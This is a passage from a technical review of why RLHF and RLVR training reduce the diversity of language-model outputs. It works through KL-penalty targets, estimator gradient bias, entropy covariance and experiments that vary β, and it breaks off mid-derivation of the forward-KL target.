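$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi(y_i \mid x) = \eta \sum_j A_j \langle g_i, g_j \rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, the sum runs over the sampled outputs, $A_j$ is the advantage of output $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of its log-probability. If A and B share most of their wording, their gradients point in similar directions and reinforcing A also raises B's probability. Shared parameters could therefore weaken the drift, or strengthen it if B resembles C.

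### Why a small β corrects the drift slowly

The KL penalty lowers the reward of each answer by $\beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{ref}(y))$, so it pulls the ratio back towards 3. This pull is zero at the start, because the policy and the reference model are identical. In the 99% row of the table, the reward gradient still raises the log-odds of A over B by 0.0091 per unit step. The penalty lowers them by 0.205β, which is 0.010 at β = 0.05 and 0.0002 at β = 0.001. At the smaller β, the reward's effect is more than 40 times as large as the penalty's.

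The return is slow even after C has disappeared. With only A and B left, the log-odds change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = -2\beta\, \pi(A)\, \pi(B) \left(\log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log 3\right)$$

The ratio recovers slowly because the product $\pi(A)\pi(B)$ is small once B has become rare, and a small β slows the recovery further. Going from a ratio of 24 back to 4 takes about 10.5/β units of training, which is 210 units at β = 0.05 and 10,500 at β = 0.001. Getting from 40% to 99% correct took about 60 units. If a developer stopped training when the reward levelled off, a model trained at β = 0.001 would keep nearly all of the excess concentration. The developer would not see this in the training curve, because restoring the ratio would improve the objective by only about 0.00016.

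A policy that cannot represent its target has a further problem that more training would not solve. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily learn to produce one valid output by memorising a single sequence of tokens, but may be unable to give every valid output exactly the right probability. Suppose a varied policy is right 98% of the time and a narrow one 99%, and the narrow one's KL from the reference model is 5 nats higher. The narrow policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.01/5 = 0.002. This is the textbook kind of mode-seeking, and it could occur alongside the drift. Dymetman presents it as a qualitative prediction and does not estimate how much diversity a real model would lose this way.

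### What sampling noise adds

Real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. With eight samples from the starting policy, B is missing from 43% of batches. Once its probability has fallen to 0.04, it is missing from 72%. If the algorithm uses the batch's average reward as its baseline, B's logit does not change in batches without B, while A's rises if the batch contains both A and C. The penalty, too, can raise B's logit only when the policy samples B.

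Averaged over many batches, these updates roughly follow the exact gradient, which always favours the answer that starts ahead. A single run can deviate from that average. An early batch with two B's and no A could put B ahead, and the drift would then favour B, so which answer wins depends partly on chance.

*When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026), which studies RLVR rather than RLHF, proves that the ideal KL-regularised objective sharpens the policy only moderately and raises the probability of every correct mode. It attributes collapse to sampling finite batches once the model has become confident. In the three-answer example, the ideal objective should likewise raise B from 0.10 to 0.25, but B falls to 0.04 without any sampling, so finite batches are not necessary for collapse.

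Without a penalty, nothing corrects noise or drift. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), also about RLVR, proves only that putting all probability on a single correct response is one of many equally good optima of the unregularised objective, although its proposition states that this is the optimum.

### Entropy and covariance

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how fast entropy falls in RLVR, not RLHF. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of training, and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain over the same steps. According to a blog summary of the paper, the experiments used three algorithms, including GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), on eleven open models from four families, with the KL penalty coefficient fixed at 0. A KL penalty in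 either direction therefore could not have caused the fall.

Cui and colleagues fitted a curve to the relation between validation performance $R$ and policy entropy $H$:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted. The quantity $e^H$ is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy, so performance rises linearly as that number falls. At zero entropy, one option is left and the curve reaches its ceiling of $b - a$. Cui and colleagues interpret this as trading entropy for performance. The fit alone cannot establish that trade, because two quantities that both change steadily during training will follow some smooth curve even if neither limits the other.

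Their theory explains when entropy falls. For small changes, entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\text{Cov}\left(\log \pi(y),\ \frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y)\right)$$

a general identity for which *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* gives a short proof. Entropy falls when outputs that are already likely gain probability, and rises when unlikely ones do. Cui and colleagues add that, under policy-gradient-like algorithms, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage. The covariance between log-probability and advantage then determines the change in entropy. In the three-answer example, the exact gradient at first raises entropy by 0.08 per unit step, since the likeliest answer is wrong and loses probability. At 90% correct, the likeliest answer is right, the covariance has changed sign, and entropy falls by 0.04 per unit step.

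Cui and colleagues report that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy and stayed mostly positive throughout training. A positive covariance would make sense if pretrained models already favour the tokens that earn rewards. But the derivation assumes that the policy is a tabular softmax, with a separate logit for every choice, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that it also assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, and reports generally small rank correlations between the covariance terms and the entropy changes in its own RLVR runs. It suggests that this is because the real optimiser differs from the assumed one. The sign of the covariance seems a reasonable guide to why entropy usually falls, but on this evidence its size does not reliably predict how much entropy a given step will remove.

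As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose restraining the updates for high-covariance tokens. This improved reasoning benchmark scores over GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one, according to the *Recipe* documentation for the training library verl. These scores don't show how many different correct answers the models can still produce.

### Inverse probability scaling

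In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu generalise the three-answer calculation. For a softmax policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward, they prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi(i)}{\pi(j)} = \pi(i) A(i) - \pi(j) A(j)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. An outcome that gets ahead receives larger updates, which put it further ahead. They conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimisation algorithm.

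The equation is right, but that conclusion is too strong. The natural policy gradient maximises the same expected reward and leaves the ratio between equally good answers unchanged. An entropy bonus or a KL penalty adds terms to the equation that can balance the drift. Sinha and colleagues also describe the ratio as growing exponentially, but that happens only if advantages stay large. When only correctness is rewarded, the advantage of a correct answer shrinks as the policy improves. In the three-answer example, the ratio eventually grows only about as fast as the square root of training time.

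The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logit of outcome $i$ then changes at the rate $r(i) - \pi(i) \sum_k r(k)$. In the example, A's logit rises at a rate of 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 and B's at 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so B catches up. Training converges when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which here means 50% each for A and B. This is more even than the 3-to-1 split of the RLHF target, so the method changes the final distribution as well as how training reaches it.

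Sinha and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world, not in RLHF. An agent starts in one corner and moves one step at a time along an axis until it chooses to stop and collect the reward of its current cell. The reward has four equally high peaks in the two-dimensional grid and sixteen in the four-dimensional one. The researchers compared GRPO, GRPO with the scaled rewards, and FlowRL, one of the methods that try to match a distribution over outcomes. All three used an entropy bonus, the same architecture and the same sampling budget. The table gives the distance between the learned distribution over cells and one proportional to reward.

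| Method | Two dimensions | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 0.003 | 0.00037 |

In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one of the four peaks, while the scaled version covered all four. The improvement was about ninefold in two dimensions and 29% in four dimensions.

FlowRL's result is hard to square with the theory, because the method belongs to a family meant to avoid plain reward maximisation, yet it collapsed just as badly. Something other than maximising expected return may therefore have contributed. One possible cause is the layout of the grid, where an agent can reach the cell (1, 1) by 2 different routes and the cell (6, 6) by 924. If the entropy bonus favours variety in routes, the optimal policy gives more probability to peaks far from the start, and a policy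 could concentrate on one of them while still matching its target.

### Overtraining

A different account puts the blame on training for too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data, with eight attempts per problem at each pass. The rewards came from a checker, so this is RLVR and not RLHF. They tracked Pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$,

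$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$ = 1/8, Pass@256 is already 1 to fourteen decimal places. Raising $p$ further improves Pass@1 but barely changes Pass@256. Since one success in eight attempts suggests a $p$ of about 1/8, Chen and colleagues count nearly every update on a problem with at least one success as overtraining for Pass@256.

During training, problems that the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3% of the total weight. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on validation problems stayed at around 72%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average Pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

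This pattern is expected from the table of A and B, where the ratio between correct answers grows fastest relative to the reward once most answers are correct. However, pass@256 measures something different from that ratio. It falls when the model almost stops solving some problems, and it would not change if the model dropped nine of ten correct methods for a problem and kept the tenth. The weight to give the 64.3% figure also depends on the algorithm. If the baseline is the group's average, a problem where all eight attempts are correct has zero advantage for every attempt and produces no reward gradient.

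The strongest evidence comes from an intervention by Chen and colleagues. When they restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Restricting updates to problems with higher success rates lowered it, and the decline grew with the success rate. The base model, the checker and the reward were the same in every case, so neither a reverse KL nor a sharper reward explains the difference. Part of it may come from the kind of update. When every attempt in a batch is wrong, the rewards can only lower the probability of the sampled answers, which spreads that probability over the alternatives.

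### Training a model to answer "1" or "2"

Equal rewards fix the target's ratio, so they also let us check whether a trained language model has gone past its target. GX-Chen and colleagues ran such a check on Qwen2.5-3B, which they prompted for a uniformly random integer that is either 1 or 2, in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, so this is RLVR with about the simplest checker possible. They trained with several random seeds and several values of β, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.03 in their main comparison.

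Most runs reached a reward close to 1. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, and most of these gave "1", which the base model already preferred.

At every β, the target for this task has the same ratio of 1s to 2s as the base model's correctly formatted answers. A policy that gives "1" 99% of the time has moved far beyond its target if the base model gives "1" in 75% of those answers, but matches its target if the base model already gives "1" in 99% of them. The appendix on this task in the October 2025 version of the paper reports only that the base model is more likely to give "1", not the ratio, so the size of the excess is unknown. A few hundred samples from the base model would be enough to estimate the ratio.

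There are still two reasons to think the collapse exceeded what the target implies. First, GX-Chen and colleagues describe the single answer as a result of the reinforcement learning, which suggests that the base model gave both numbers. Second, if most of the collapsed runs settled on "1", the others must have settled on "2". The target can't favour "2" when the base model favours "1", so those runs moved away from their target. Noise followed by self-reinforcement would produce this split among runs that start from the same model.

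The target distribution in this experiment leaves the ratio unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues' project page calls collapse "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution", which describes this experiment poorly.

### KL estimators and their gradients

So far the policy has followed the gradient of the stated objective, at least on average. Many training runs do not, because of how the code handles the KL penalty. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so the code estimates the reverse KL from the policy's own samples. Three estimators are common. With $w = \pi_{ref}(y)/\pi(y)$, they are

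$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ equal the reverse KL, and $k_3$ usually varies less between samples. The average of $k_2$ only approximates the reverse KL, and is closest when the two models are similar.

The code can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, where it is treated as a constant, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator can have the right average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy alters both the value of the estimate for a given sample and the probability of drawing that sample. Putting the estimate in the reward captures only the change in probability, while putting it in the loss captures only the change in value.

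For example, a reference model might give three answers to a prompt probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, while the policy gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A penalty should lower the probability of the first answer and restore that of the second, which has fallen from 0.4 to 0.05. The table shows the average push on the three logits, per unit of β, for a softmax policy trained on fresh samples.

| Estimator | Place | Push on the three logits | Penalty with this gradient |
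|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | −0.18, +0.12, +0.05 | Reverse KL |
| $k_1$ | Loss | 0, 0, 0 | None |
| $k_2$ | Reward | +0.09, −0.09, 0.00 | Neither KL |
| $k_2$ | Loss | −0.18, +0.12, +0.05 | Reverse KL |
| $k_3$ | Reward | +0.22, −0.23, 0.00 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| $k_3$ | Loss | −0.40, +0.35, +0.05 | Forward KL |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the KL penalty pushes the policy further towards collapse. The answer that has become too rare has $w = 8$ and a $k_3$ of 4.9, so the code subtracts a large amount from its reward each time the policy produces it. The dominant answer loses only 0.14. The rare answer's $k_3$ is correctly large, because that answer contributes a lot to the divergence, but lowering its reward makes it rarer still.

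With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient for each sample is $-w \nabla \log \pi(y)$, plus a term that averages to zero. Multiplying by $w$ turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference model's, which gives the gradient of the forward KL. Shah and colleagues report that popular implementations of GRPO use $k_3$ this way. According to GX-Chen and colleagues, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) also points out that GRPO may have estimated the forward KL instead of the intended reverse KL. For a language model, the calculation applies to each next token, given the text the policy has written so far.

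If a GRPO run with this penalty loses diversity, the direction of the penalty is therefore a doubtful explanation, because the penalty has the gradient of the supposedly mass-covering KL. The penalty also protects diversity less in practice than in theory. If the policy's probability for the 0.4 answer fell to 0.0001, the weight $w$ would be 4,000, but the policy would produce that answer only once in 10,000 samples. In most runs, the penalty would make no correction for a long time and then a very large one.

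Shah and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with $k_1$ or $k_3$ in either the reward or the loss. They measured accuracy, not diversity. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. It broke down with $k_3$ in the reward, which fits the sign of the push in the table. With $k_1$ in the loss, training became unstable for Qwen at β = 0.1 and 1, and for Llama at every β they tried except 0.1. They had expected the same behaviour as with β = 0, because this penalty has no effect on average. But a term that averages to zero still adds noise to each update, and β multiplies that noise.

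Of the four configurations, only $k_1$ in the reward has an unbiased gradient, and it also led to better accuracy than the other three. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports gains of up to 6 percentage points over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, from a method with a corrected KL objective. That method also changes the importance sampling and updates the reference model during training, so the KL correction may not account for the whole gain.

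PPO's clipping also departs from the stated gradient. It has no effect on the first update after sampling, when the new and old policies are identical, so it matters only if the algorithm makes several updates on one batch. In the example with A and B, a full unit step multiplies A's probability by 1.28 and B's by 1.13. With ε = 0.2, clipping would remove the gradient on A before the gradient on B, which would slow the concentration. But clipping can also reduce diversity if the penalty is in the reward, because the penalty is then part of the advantage and a clipped token loses its penalty gradient along with its reward gradient. A penalty in the loss still applies to clipped tokens. Determining which effect is larger in a real run would take experiments.

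### What carries over to a learned reward

The language-model experiments by Cui et al., Chen et al. and Shah et al. all used RLVR, as did the "1 or 2" runs. The algebra behind them holds for any reward, but several things change when the reward is learned.

Reward models rarely give two good answers exactly the same score, so the training path and the target can favour different answers. Suppose A scores 1.0, B scores 1.1 and C scores 0, with the same starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. At β = 0.05, the target makes B about 2.5 times as likely as A, but the exact gradient starts by raising A's logit by 0.177 and B's by only 0.069. The first step would favour B only if B's reward were above 2. Once C's probability is near zero, training turns towards B, but slowly. With A at 0.95 and B at 0.05, the reward gradient changes their log-odds at less than a tenth of the initial speed. A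 run that stops early could therefore concentrate on A even though its own objective favours B.

A pass/fail reward also stops favouring some samples over others once they all pass. A learned reward still gives them slightly different scores, so the pressure to concentrate probability on the higher-scoring samples lasts as long as training does. Overtraining is therefore at least as plausible in RLHF, although the results of Chen and colleagues don't show how large it would be there.

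The GRPO findings about KL estimators apply mainly to RLHF run with GRPO-style code. Shah and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. With $k_1$ and fresh samples, this gives the correct reverse-KL gradient.

Inverse probability scaling would need the most adaptation. It requires rewards that are never negative, and adding a constant to every reward changes its solution. Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero, so the constant would be arbitrary. The method also estimates an outcome's probability from how often it occurs in a group of samples. If all 16 essays in a group are different, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by 16 and GRPO's normalisation cancels that factor. Someone would first have to decide which essays count as the same outcome.

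In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a learned reward model that scored its responses to user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With the ordinary reward, GRPO lowered embedding-based diversity from 0.220 to 0.193, and RLOO, a similar algorithm, lowered it to 0.192, with standard errors just under 0.01. The number of distinct answers among ten samples fell only slightly, from 4.01 to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, and lexical diversity rose. This loss is much milder than in the "1 or 2" task, and it could come from the target, the path towards it or both.

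Researchers could use an existing RLHF model, without further training, to separate the concentration implied by the objective from the concentration added by optimisation. The log-ratio formula gives the target's log-odds for any two sampled outputs to the same prompt, and every term in it is computable. If the policy's log-odds are consistently more extreme than the target's, training has concentrated the policy more than the objective implies.

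## Experiments that vary the strength of the KL penalty

If the reverse-KL penalty causes the loss of diversity, weakening it should bring some diversity back. If the penalty instead preserves diversity that optimizing the reward would otherwise remove from the reference model, strengthening it should help. Several groups have trained models at different values of β, and their results conflict.

### The summarisation sweep

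Kirk and colleagues trained their LLaMA summariser with RLHF at β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, hoping that a higher β would increase diversity in exchange for some performance. For each value, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a reference summary, and computed the lexical, embedding-based and inference-based diversity scores. A higher β generally lowered the win rate, as they expected, but it also lowered per-input diversity instead of raising it.

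A stronger penalty should bring the policy closer to the SFT model, which wins less often and writes more varied summaries. The win rate did fall towards the SFT model's, but the summaries became less varied, and these two changes are hard to reconcile.

The evidence is thin for such a surprising result. Kirk and colleagues plot the scores without tabulating them and don't say how many seeds they ran at each β. Their error bars show how much per-input diversity varies between posts, not how much it would vary between training runs. They saw little variation between RLHF seeds in their experiments with OPT models, but they reported this while discussing learning rates, and it may not apply to diversity. They also don't report the final KL, reward and summary length for each β, which would help explain the result.

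### What a large β should rule out

At the usual β of 0.05, the OPT models' lexical score for 16 summaries of one post fell from about 0.8 after SFT to between 0.07 and 0.16 after RLHF, depending on model size. Sixteen identical summaries would score about 1/16, or 0.06, so the largest model, which scored 0.07, was writing almost the same summary every time.

A policy that always writes one summary has a KL from the SFT model equal to minus the log-probability of that summary under the SFT model. For a 30-token summary with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, this is 15 nats. Suppose switching to this policy raises the average reward by 2. This is a generous assumption, since the mean reward plotted for the main LLaMA run spans only about −1 to 1. The table shows whether the gain in reward would exceed the added KL penalty at each β in the sweep.

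| β | Penalty for always writing one summary | Change in the objective compared with the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | +1.85 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | +1.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | −5.5 |
| 1.0 | 15 | −13 |

The reward gained from complete collapse can outweigh the KL penalty at the two lower values of β, but the penalty far exceeds the gain at the two higher ones. A policy that collapsed at β = 1 would score much worse on the objective than the model it started from.

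Partial narrowing raises the KL much less. If the log-probability of each token has a variance of about 1.5, sampling the SFT model at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 1 would add only about 1.4 nats of KL for a 30-token summary but remove about 11 nats of entropy. For small changes, the KL grows with the square of the change, while the entropy falls in direct proportion to it. A model trained at β = 1 could therefore stay close to the SFT model and still be noticeably less varied. But the penalty for the same narrowing is even smaller at β = 0.01, so this doesn't explain why diversity was lower at higher β.

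### Possible explanations

Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result, and the explanations below are inferences that nobody seems to have tested on their models.

The target's entropy need not rise with β, so the policies might have been following their targets. This could explain a dip in the middle of the range, but it is a weaker explanation at β = 1, where the penalty keeps the target close to the SFT model unless the reward differences are large. The target at β = 0.01 would also have to be more varied than the target at β = 1, although a small β normally concentrates probability on a few high-scoring summaries.

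Another possibility is that training gave the entropy part of the penalty too little weight relative to the part that favours likely text. If the entropy part had only a fraction $f$ of its proper weight, the optimum would become

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{1/f} \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{f\beta}\right)$$

With $f = 0.5$, even an enormous β would lead to the square of the reference distribution, renormalised. Sampling the SFT model at a temperature of 0.5 would give the same distribution if the temperature applied to whole summaries. A stronger penalty would then push the policy towards the SFT model's most likely summaries. However, subtracting the log-ratio from the reward weights both parts correctly when the samples are fresh. Kirk and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 256 samples, so clipping could have distorted the later passes, but there is no evidence that it did so in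 this way.

Summary length may also have changed with β. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention in *ARMOR*, a paper on training reasoning models, that developers often put the KL penalty in the loss to avoid penalising long responses. Kirk and colleagues put it in the reward, where it adds up over the tokens. If a policy's average log-ratio to the reference model is 0.1 per token, ending a summary ten tokens early reduces the penalty by 1 at β = 1, but by only 0.01 at β = 0.01. Shorter summaries leave less room for variation, and only the lexical diversity score corrects for length.

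The runs may also have differed in how close they were to convergence. Kirk and colleagues stopped their main run early because PPO had converged after about 250 steps. They chose its learning rate by comparing the reward reached with five candidates, and they don't mention repeating that search for each β. If the run at β = 0.01 was further from convergence than the others, it could have kept more of the SFT model's variety.

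None of these accounts removes the basic difficulty that, with a correctly implemented penalty, the optimum approaches the more diverse SFT model as β grows. Training starts from that same model, so the policy can already represent it, even though Kirk and colleagues froze 80% of the layers. If diversity keeps falling as β grows, the most likely causes are the training path, an implementation error or chance, so the result is poor evidence that the reverse-KL objective favours narrow outputs.

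### Other runs with RLHF

The results of other RLHF experiments mostly conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues' sweep. A higher β was associated with more diversity in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, higher entropy per token in one of Xiao and colleagues' two models, and a smaller loss of steerability in Dierking and colleagues' runs. But none of these experiments covers the sweep's hundredfold range, and only the first directly measures the diversity of sampled outputs, so they don't amount to a failed replication.

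A fairer comparison would match models by their KL from the SFT model. Two runs with different β usually end at different KLs, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of moving further from the SFT model. A run at β = 0.01 should pass through small values of KL early in training, so researchers could compare one of its early checkpoints with the final model from a run at β = 1. If both were 2 nats from the SFT model and the β = 1 model was still less diverse, KL could not explain the difference. Researchers could also match checkpoints by reward, to see which β gives more diversity for the same improvement. Kirk and colleagues' published results don't allow either comparison.

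### A planning task where the penalty preserves diversity

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied a task whose distinct correct answers are easy to count. They generated a network of 100 nodes with one-way links and trained a one-layer transformer to write a path from a given start to a given destination. They used SFT on random paths, then reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. This is RLVR on a very small model, not RLHF. They measured diversity as the average number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples for the same start and destination.

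Without a KL penalty, training accuracy reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of distinct paths kept falling until the model gave only one path for each pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs also declined as training continued. With a penalty, the model kept many different paths but made more mistakes on the training pairs. Across the several strengths tested, stronger penalties gave more distinct correct paths and lower training accuracy. The penalty is the reverse KL, so the supposedly mode-seeking term preserved diversity in this experiment.

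#### Why diversity falls after accuracy is perfect

Wang and colleagues prove that without a penalty, the policy becomes less even on average with every update, even when all its answers are already correct. They measure evenness by the KL from a uniform distribution over the valid next nodes to the policy. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The algorithm samples one of them, rewards it and raises its probability. With a step size of 1, the sampled node's probability rises to 0.73 and the other's falls to 0.27. Each node's probability is still 0.5 when averaged over the two possible samples, but the policy becomes less even whichever node is sampled. This random drift accumulates over further updates because nothing brings the policy back.

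The proof assumes that the algorithm doesn't subtract a baseline from the reward. With a group-average baseline, the drift stops once every answer in the group is correct. PPO's learned baseline is less exact, and Kirk and colleagues also normalised advantages, which keeps updates from shrinking just because little reward remains to be gained. Drift could therefore have contributed to the narrowing of their summarisers. But a larger β should counteract the drift more strongly, so drift alone doesn't explain the direction of the trend they found when they varied β.

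#### What the penalty changes

With a penalty of strength λ, Wang and colleagues show that the probability $q(k)$ of moving to node $k$, for a given current node and destination, settles in one of two ways. Either it is zero, or

$$q(k) \propto q_{base}(k) \exp\left(\frac{p(k)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $q_{base}$ is the model before reinforcement learning and $p(k)$ is the probability that a path continuing through $k$ turns out to be valid. The first case is a matter of optimisation dynamics, because a node that never appears in a sample cannot recover, whereas the exact RLHF optimum has full support.

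The formula also implies that a stronger penalty makes the policy choose invalid options more often. Suppose every valid choice leads to a correct path, every invalid one leads to failure, and the base model puts 30% of its probability on invalid choices. The policy almost never makes an invalid choice at λ = 0.1, but does so about 5% of the time at λ = 0.5 and about 14% at λ = 1. The ratios between the probabilities of the valid choices are the same at all three values of λ.

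Even if those ratios don't depend on λ, a stronger penalty may have given more distinct correct paths because it counteracts random drift more effectively. Another possible reason is that some valid choices lead to success more often than others. If 99% of the paths through one node succeed and 95% of those through another do, and the base model gave the two nodes equal probability, the formula makes the first 1.5 times as likely as the second at λ = 0.1 and 55 times as likely at λ = 0.01. The reward for a whole path is either 0 or 1, but these small differences in success rate act like a graded reward while the model is still making mistakes.

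This sharpening comes partly from Wang and colleagues' loss, which penalises each token for its own log-ratio and ignores those of later tokens. Under the sequence-level objective, if the base model's own paths succeeded at those two rates, the ratio would approach 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, as λ went to zero. A token-by-token penalty can therefore have a narrower optimum than the sequence-level objective it is meant to implement.

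In a second experiment, some of the reinforcement learning problems were new to the model. Without a penalty, it gradually forgot paths it had learned during SFT, while a strong penalty kept it from learning new ones. The best balance was at λ = 0.0001. This experiment measured accuracy with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, so it doesn't show how many alternatives the model kept.

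### Accuracy is not diversity

Much of the recent work on KL penalties uses RLVR rather than RLHF to train models to solve mathematics problems, and it usually reports accuracy. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with GRPO at β = 0.001 and with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The table gives the best accuracy over all test questions.

| Model | GRPO, β = 0.001 | DAPO, no penalty |
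|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1% | 60.7% |

DAPO also uses a higher upper clipping limit, so the penalty may not explain the difference. These scores, too, come from greedy decoding, so they would be the same even if the model had lost every alternative solution. They are taken from each run's best checkpoint and don't show any later decline.

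Lu and colleagues also report that DAPO's accuracy eventually collapsed. Their method has no KL penalty either, but it varies the prompt template during training and rewards the model for following each template's format. A Qwen2.5-Math model trained this way kept improving for more than 2,000 steps, so a KL penalty is not the only way to stabilise a long training run.

### When the two directions of KL disagree

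Huang and colleagues varied β and measured both directions of KL, which makes their experiment more informative about the mode-seeking explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until just before its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, began to fall. They then continued training from this checkpoint with β between 0.001 and 1, using the checkpoint as the reference model instead of an SFT model as in RLHF.

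Without a penalty, accuracy began to fall immediately. Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy stopped improving but did not fall. After 100 further steps, a higher β had greatly reduced the reverse KL but had reduced the forward KL much less.

Huang and colleagues see this as evidence that reverse KL is mode-seeking. They argue that the policy can drop valid solutions with little penalty, and that the large forward KL shows it did. The measurement suggests that the policy covered the reference distribution poorly, although they did not count distinct solutions in these runs. The cause is less clear, because their main runs used the $k_3$ estimator in the loss, which on fresh samples has the gradient of the forward KL at each token. The gap between the two divergences therefore appeared under a penalty that, in expectation, should have restored the missing solutions.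 They repeated the accuracy measurements with $k_2$, which has the reverse-KL gradient, and saw the same pattern of delayed decline and stagnation.

A simpler explanation is sampling. Suppose the reference model gives three solutions to a problem probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Under a weak penalty, the policy almost stops producing the second solution and often produces the third. A stronger penalty makes the third solution rare again, but the second almost never appears in the samples, so training doesn't restore it.

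| | Probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty | 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.50 | 1.96 | 4.12 |
| Strong penalty | 0.9899, 0.0001, 0.01 | 0.68 | 3.82 |

The reverse KL falls by about 65% and the forward KL by only 7%, much as in the experiment. The stronger penalty removes an unusual solution without restoring the missing one, so the model is less diverse than under the weak penalty. This could happen with a penalty in either direction, as long as the training samples come only from the policy. A stronger penalty might reduce diversity in a finite RLHF run in the same way, though nobody has shown that this happened in Kirk and colleagues' summarisers.

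Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy fits this explanation. They drop the KL penalty and add one correct solution, sampled from the reference model, to each group of 16 training samples. This alone stopped the decline in accuracy. With a further change to the objective, the share of problems that the Qwen2.5 model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 60.5% to 62.3%, averaged over three benchmarks. The gain is small, and the metric counts solved problems rather than different solutions to the same problem.

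## Experiments that vary the divergence

Researchers can replace the reverse KL in RLHF in two places. They can change the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, which changes the target distribution. They can also keep the same target and change the divergence that training minimises between the policy and that target. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged and affects only how a policy that doesn't fully match the target differs from it. Researchers cite both kinds of experiment as evidence that the reverse KL is mode-seeking, but only the second kind tests that claim.

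Both kinds of experiment also need to compare runs that reach a similar reward or end at a similar distance from the reference model. A policy that has barely moved from the reference model keeps most of its diversity under any divergence, so a gain in diversity between unmatched runs is weak evidence that the change of divergence caused it.

### The target under a forward-KL penalty

With a forward-KL penalty, the objective for a single prompt is

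$$J_{fwd}(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y) \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Adding a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1, and setting the derivative to zero, gives the target that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{ref}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

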